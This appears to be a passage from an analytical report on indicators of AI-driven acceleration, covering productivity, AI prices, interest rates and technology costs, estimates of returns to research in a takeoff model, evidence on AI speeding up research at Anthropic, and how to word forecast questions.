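where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Cheaper AI therefore raises AI's share if σ is above one and lowers it if σ is below one. For computers, software and communications equipment together, Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the response to a change in price corresponds to a σ of about 0.59. A halving of the price would then reduce this capital's income relative to labour's by about a quarter.

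This estimate uses data from 12 countries between 1998 and 2019, when software mostly helped people work. AI that can do a whole job might have a much higher σ. A rise in AI's share across ordinary industries would therefore suggest that AI had begun to replace labour easily. A falling share could mean either that firms aren't adopting AI or that they use a great deal of it and pay very little for it.

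### The rental price of AI

The other indicator Bontadini and colleagues propose is the price of using a given amount of AI capability. Companies publish prices when they release a model, so the data are available almost immediately. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that the price fell 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026, which is close to Zhu's main estimate.

A falling rental price shows that AI is improving, or that its sellers are accepting lower margins. It doesn't show whether buyers get anything useful from AI. The rental price may even rise at first when progress speeds up. The server in the growth-accounting example, which loses 30% of its value a year, has to earn 35 cents a year for every dollar invested. If better chips start arriving faster and the server loses 50% a year, it has to earn 55 cents. Investors may therefore put off investing until rents rise, and buyers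 benefit from the faster progress only as the new chips become common.

### Long-term interest rates

Financial markets could respond before AI changes the economy at all. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates should rise. If people value consumption by its logarithm, as Jones and Klenow assume,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + expected growth in consumption

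where the real rate is the rate after inflation. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in 2023 to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, because long-term real rates were low. They pointed out that fear of extinction would also raise rates, since there is no point in saving for a future that may not come. A rise in rates therefore cannot show whether investors expect AI to go well.

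Low long-term interest rates are strong evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they consider it impossible. Suppose they see a 10% chance of growth so fast that an extra dollar in thirty years would be worth almost nothing to them. That would lower the price of a thirty-year bond by about 10% today and raise its annual yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise the yield by 2.3 points. Changes in government borrowing can easily move long-term rates by 0.35 points. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can also raise them, whether or not the investment pays off.

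Interest rates also reflect only what investors believe, and investors have no special knowledge of how AI research is going. The advantage of interest rates is that they respond quickly, because inflation-protected bonds trade every working day.

### Batteries and solar panels

If AI made research in general more productive, physical technologies should start to improve faster. Their costs are easier to interpret than the price of AI because the units don't change. A kilowatt-hour of battery storage is the same amount of energy now as it was in 2016.

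Doyne Farmer and François Lafond studied how well past trends predict such costs in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They took more than fifty technologies and repeatedly forecast each one's later costs using only the earlier data. A simple model described the errors fairly well. In it, the logarithm of cost falls at a steady average rate, with a random shock each year that permanently shifts the path. If the shocks are independent,

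variance of forecast error = K² × (t + t² ÷ m)

Here K is the typical size of a yearly shock, *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new shocks and the second from error in the estimated trend. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in successive years are related, which makes forecast errors larger than this formula implies.

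Suppose a technology has become about 10% cheaper a year for 20 years, with shocks of about 15%, which is roughly the record of solar panels. If AI doubled the rate of improvement, costs would take about 16 years to fall outside the range expected from the old trend, or two and a half years if AI tripled it. A sharp drop in battery prices in a single year is therefore no evidence of faster research. Prices rose in 2022 when lithium became expensive and fell about 20% in 2024, partly because manufacturers had built too many factories.

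Following many technologies at once works much better. With 25 similar technologies whose shocks were unrelated, one year of data would be enough to detect a doubling in the rate of progress. In practice they share some shocks, such as changes in the price of energy, and if the correlation between any two is 0.2, detection takes about two and a third years. That is fast for such direct evidence that AI is speeding up progress outside software, but those years start only when better products go on sale. A battery chemistry that AI discovers today may first need years of testing and factory building.

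### Papers, patents and proofs

Counts of papers and patents were always a rough measure of research, but they had some meaning because each item took a lot of work, so people mostly wrote up ideas that seemed worth the effort. AI makes papers and patents easier to write, so that effort no longer filters out weaker ideas.

Suppose a field produces 10,000 ideas a year worth at least $100 each, and 100 of them are worth at least $10,000. When writing up an idea costs $10,000, researchers publish only those 100. If AI cuts the cost to $100, they publish all 10,000. The number of papers rises a hundredfold, but the additional ideas are each worth less than $10,000, and most may be worth little more than $100.

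Something like this has already started. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that researchers who appeared to have started using language models posted over a third more papers than before. Patent counts have the same weakness, and they lag further because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after the first filing.

Counting mathematical results can be a very poor measure of progress. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) mentions that OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof he had found with Claude. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. A count of results would treat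 the October release as hundreds of times as important as this proof.

Nobody buys theorems, so the proof has no price to correct the count with. At most, GDP includes the computing and salaries that went into finding it, as research investment valued at cost. If AI makes the next such proof a hundred times cheaper to find, a cost-based measure will record a hundredth as much research output for it.

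Progress on a list of problems that experts drew up in advance is a better measure, because AI can't inflate it with easy items. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had tried to prove for well over a century. The proof of that hypothesis is strong evidence that AI can now contribute to the hardest research. But a computer can check a proof within days, while a drug has to go through years of trials, so progress in mathematics is weak evidence of how soon other fields will speed up.

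### Ranking the indicators

The table ranks the indicators by how strongly a clear change in each should persuade a forecaster that AI was speeding up progress beyond the AI industry. Productivity ranks first despite its delay because it covers almost the whole business economy and a large, lasting rise would be hard to dismiss. The best version is total factor productivity (TFP) adjusted for idle capacity, which has not accelerated so far. Data for individual industries arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 came out in November 2026.

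The measures in the lower rows are also worth watching because they respond sooner. A sharp change in several of them at once would justify revising a forecast before productivity data could confirm the change, particularly if AI laboratories were also reporting faster research.

| Rank | Indicator | What a clear change would show | How soon | What could mimic it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Productivity, ideally TFP adjusted for idle capacity | More output from the same inputs | At least 4 years for a 1-point rise, 6 to 12 months for 3 points | Business cycles, release of surplus workers, returns on unrecorded investment |
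| 2 | Costs of many physical technologies | Faster progress outside software | 1 to 3 years after better products go on sale, if progress doubles | Material prices, overcapacity |
| 3 | AI capital's share of income in ordinary industries | Firms replacing labour with AI | 1 to 2 years | Market power, growth in other cloud services |
| 4 | Labour's share of all income | Production depending less on people | Published within weeks, but needs years of data | Price surges, taxes, market power |
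| 5 | Fixed lists of unsolved problems | AI doing difficult research | At once | Problems that few people had tried |
| 6 | Long-term real interest rates | Investors expecting much faster growth, or a catastrophe | At once | Government borrowing, data-centre investment |
| 7 | Rental price of AI | AI getting better or cheaper | Within weeks | Subsidies, shrinking profit margins |
| 8 | Counts of papers and patents | Very little | Months for papers, 18 months or more for patents | Cheaper writing |

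## How can measurement error mislead a takeoff forecast?

Many forecasters expect a takeoff in AI capability to come from AI taking over the research that improves AI. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a loop in which better AI can do more research, and that research can lead to still better AI. In the simplest model, whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how fast technology has improved relative to research effort. Forecasters have to measure both, and a modest error in either can turn a forecast of takeoff into a forecast of slowdown.

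### The research feedback model

More research speeds up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder:

growth rate of technology = c × research effort ÷ technology^β

Here c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth that a given team can produce. Integrating the equation over time shows that technology rises with cumulative research effort to the power 1/β. That exponent is the returns to research, *r*, the percentage gain in technology from each 1% increase in cumulative effort.

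Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and "technology" means how efficiently AI software uses them. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last:

- If r is 1, it takes twice as much research. Twice as many researchers finish it in the same time.
- If r is 2, it takes only 1.41 times as much, so each doubling comes sooner than the one before.
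- If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much, and progress slows.

Progress therefore accelerates only if r is above 1, in which case growth is hyperbolic.

Nobody can observe r directly. But if research effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative effort has grown at that rate too, so

r = growth of technology ÷ growth of research effort

Suppose research effort has grown 1.0 a year in logs (2.7-fold), and measured progress is 1.1 a year (threefold). Then r is 1.1 and the model predicts acceleration. If true progress was only 0.8 a year (2.2-fold), r is 0.8 and the model predicts a slowdown. The table shows what happens if AI researchers take over at the old pace of progress:

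| Progress per year, in logs | r | First doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 11 months | 4.5 years |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 months | 19 days |

Mismeasuring effort can cause the same problem. If the forecaster overlooked some of the effort and it actually grew 1.4 a year, measured progress of 1.1 again gives an r of 0.8. A steady error matters little when looking for a break in a trend, but it can reverse a takeoff forecast.

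### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of US total factor productivity (TFP) by research effort, which they measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Since the 1930s, effort had risen 23-fold, or about 4.3% a year, while TFP growth had fallen, so growth per unit of effort had dropped by a factor of 41.

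Understated TFP growth cannot overturn the finding that research has become less productive. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, so growth would also have had to rise 23-fold for research to have stayed as productive as it was then. If growth was 2% a year in the 1930s, it would have to be 46% now.

The effect on r is larger but still not decisive. TFP growth averages about 1.6% or 1.7% a year in the paper's figures, which makes r about 0.4. The Boskin Commission's estimate implies that growth figures miss 0.4 points a year from better quality and new products. Adding those points raises r to about 0.5, and adding a full point raises it to 0.6. For r to reach 1, statisticians would have had to miss more than 2.5 points of growth every year for about seven decades. The true r would also be higher if more research went unrecorded in the 1930s, when fewer firms had formal laboratories,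 because effort would then have grown less than 23-fold.

An r of 0.4 for the whole economy doesn't rule out an AI takeoff, because r depends on what we count as technology. Bloom and colleagues also studied computer chips, whose density rose about 35% a year while research effort rose about 7% a year. By that measure, r is about 5. The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much research a given set of chips can do.

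### Returns to research on AI software

Falling AI prices overstate progress in software because they also reflect cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects by using prices for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers have little room to charge more than their costs. They then divided by the fall in chip prices. Prices for a given benchmark score had fallen five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms explained only about a threefold improvement. They note that a separate study of energy efficiency found a similar 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after controlling for hardware.

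If research effort grew by 1.0 a year in logs, a forecaster who used the full price fall would estimate r at 1.6 to 2.3. The threefold figure gives 1.1, which is too close to 1 to tell acceleration from slowdown. That estimate is also rough, because the definition of algorithmic progress behind it includes better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. Some of the gain may depend on the cost of building the larger model.

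Data on research effort are worse, because AI companies publish little about how many people do research or how much computing their experiments use. Suppose a company's research staff doubles every year, its computing for experiments triples, and progress is threefold a year. A forecaster who counts only staff gets an r of 1.6. If the two inputs matter equally, effort grows faster than staff, and r is only 1.2.

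Accounting for experiments also raises the threshold for acceleration. With fixed chips, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%, because they have to share the same computing for experiments. Progress would then accelerate only if r exceeded 2. If better software also proportionally reduces the computing that experiments need, the threshold falls back to 1. The same progress data can therefore support a forecast with or without acceleration, depending on how much better software reduces that computing, which nobody has measured well.

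In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing can replace each other, using data from four AI companies. In one version of their model, the elasticity of substitution is about 2.6, meaning that they replace each other easily. In another, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, the elasticity is about zero, so extra researchers are useless without extra computing.

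Published estimates of r span a correspondingly wide range. A 2025 model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that the data behind the debate are weaker than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve them. That seems right, since better statistics on past progress would not be enough to settle what happens when labour grows and computing does not.

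### Faster tasks and faster research

AI can speed up research without doing all of it, so forecasters also look for signs that it already helps. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, with AI use randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. METR (2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers estimated that it had made them about 20% faster.

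In a follow-up using later tools, developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. By then many developers were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. If those were the tasks where it helped most, the follow-up understated the gain. In a personal analysis, Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR writes that this reluctance eventually made such a trial impossible. Kwa also notes that people in a METR survey reported roughly a twofold gain. Self-reports like these have become more important, while the trials that could check them have become harder to run.

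Companies also count code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding, and output depends equally on code and everything else, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at 2.5, because AI probably helps more with routine code than with important code.

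Even that may be too high. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If AI-written code at Anthropic is 1.8 times as long as human-written code that does the same thing, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold and a researcher's output roughly doubles. Kwa also mentions code that people would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of a project's dependencies.

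Doubling a researcher's output less than doubles the pace of research. Kwa cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which research speed is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. With computing held constant, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and a twofold gain makes it 1.5 times as fast. An eightfold increase in code could therefore make research only 50% faster.

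Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In March 2026, their median estimate was a fourfold increase in their own output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a true fourfold gain was very unlikely. By November, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold.

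### Has AI progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at research progress rather than at tasks or code. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

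Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the data give central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Capability scales are less reliable for comparing the size of advances than for ranking models.

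Leaving out unreleased models can also mislead a forecast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Adding internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The acceleration could also have other causes. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress had already sped up around 2024, when companies released the first reasoning models, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

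METR is confident that faster growth in computing for training did not cause the recent acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that computing for experiments is a likely cause. In Greenblatt's formula, computing for experiments would have to be about 4.7 times its old trend to double the pace of research by itself, but only 2.2 times to explain half of the doubling. The smaller increase is plausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, so the 80% is probably the least reliable number in the calculation.

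If AI did cause the doubling, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra notes that better models come from both more computing power for training and better software. If each contributed half of past progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If experiments matter as much as labour, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra considers a range of four to nine, then guesses about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

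That is close to the twelvefold gain that staff report, but the match is weak evidence. The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, and developers' reports have been badly wrong before.

Tests of whole research projects produce less dramatic results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave AI agents a problem that people had solved in a recent paper the models had not seen. The agents had to invent a training technique. Despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the best agent achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies.

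These results cover very few problems, and they don't contradict METR's estimate, because AI can make research much faster by doing the engineering while people choose the ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The difference between speeding up research and doing all of it matters for a forecast, because the feedback model's prediction of runaway progress applies to AI that does all the research.

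### From one estimate to a date

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts earlier within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is consistent with 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 is 1.74). They now expect a superhuman AI researcher (roughly, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers) in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Even the author with the shortest timelines had previously given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

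Several methods contribute to the new forecast:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

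The methods look independent, but they all rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, so an error in that evidence could shift several dates together.

The 1.7 is also much less certain than it looks. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4. At the same share, the all-developer figure of 1.4 becomes 1.3. If AI instead accounts for half of a doubling, the result is 1.4.

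Keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate of a 1.7 speed-up treats a noisy estimate as if it were accurate. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive earlier model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Suppose a forecaster had expected 1.25, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more, and treats METR's range as a 90% interval. Combining that forecast with METR's estimate gives a best estimate of about 1.4. METR saw evidence that the public did not, which justifies giving its estimate more weight than this, but it doesn't justify ignoring the earlier forecast.

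Errors in self-reports can matter less than one might expect if they stay in proportion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolated the extra speed that AI gives software engineers, meaning the speed-up minus one. Suppose reported speed-ups rise from 4 to 12 in eight months, and the forecast event requires a speed-up of 50:

| True speed-up over the eight months | Further time until it reaches 50 |
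|---|---|
| 4 to 12 (reports are accurate) | 9 months |
| 2 to 6 (reports are always double the truth) | 11 months |
| 4 to 6 (reports were accurate but are now double) | 3 years |

Constant exaggeration overstates the current level but understates growth, so the two errors partly cancel. Exaggeration that grows over time can mislead a forecast much more, and it could easily happen as AI tools become more enjoyable to use.

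Even an accurate forecast of automated AI research would not be enough to predict when AI will surpass experts in every field. Tadepalli points out that other fields may need data that AI research alone cannot supply, and METR's findings are not evidence for or against this.

### Wording a forecast question

An uncertain measurement makes it unclear whether a forecast was right. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised productivity growth for the year to the third quarter of 2025 from 1.9% to 2.5%, the answer to "Did productivity grow more than 2%?" changed from no to yes, even though the growth being measured was the same.

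Capability thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used the private version of the company's report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The uncertainty was too large for any measurement to show whether the true factor was above or below 2.

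Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* suggests measuring an economic takeoff by the time between 5% and 20% annual GDP growth, excluding recoveries from disasters and wars. The gap between those thresholds is far larger than ordinary revisions, but a usable question also has to specify which release counts. For example:

> Will US labour productivity outside farming grow by more than 4% a year, on average, between the fourth quarters of 2027 and 2029, according to the first figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes after 1 April 2031?

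The date leaves time for the largest revisions. The two-year average reduces noise, and the 4% threshold is nearly double the average since 1947. A revision of 0.6 points could change the answer only if the first estimate were between about 3.4% and 4.6%. Forecasters who need an earlier answer can ask a second question about the first published estimate, as long as they don't treat the two questions as the same.

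A forecasting question that compares two periods should take both figures from the same release and name a substitute in case the agency stops publishing the series. Even within one release, an improvement in methods that the agency applies only to recent years could look like an acceleration, so the question should also state how it would resolve in that case. For a capability index, the question should fix the benchmarks and the statistical model in advance. Epoch AI changed the model behind its index in autumn 2026, and such a change could determine whether a score passes 175.

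It is better to ask forecasters for probabilities at several thresholds than at one, because a small revision to the data then changes only one answer. Whether AI caused the change should be a separate question with its own judge, because two forecasters could otherwise agree on every statistic and still disagree about who was right.

### Which way each error pushes the forecast

The directions below assume that the forecaster does not correct for the error:

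| Error | What it does to the estimate | Effect on the forecast | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed quality gains | Understates past progress, so r is too low | Takeoff looks later or less likely | Recalculate r with a range of plausible price indices and check whether it crosses 1 |
| Contaminated benchmarks | Make newer models look better than they are, so r is too high | Takeoff looks earlier | Test old and new models on fresh questions that developers have never seen |
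| Uncounted research inputs | Understate growth in effort, so r is too high, or credit AI with gains from extra computing | Takeoff looks earlier | Have auditors record staff, experiment computing and data spending separately |
| Self-reported speed-up | Overstates how much AI helps, especially if exaggeration grows | Takeoff looks earlier | Time randomly assigned tasks; if people refuse to work without AI, compare new models with old ones |
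| Price cuts from thinner margins | Look like better software, so r is too high | Takeoff looks earlier | Use open-weight prices and subtract the fall in chip prices |
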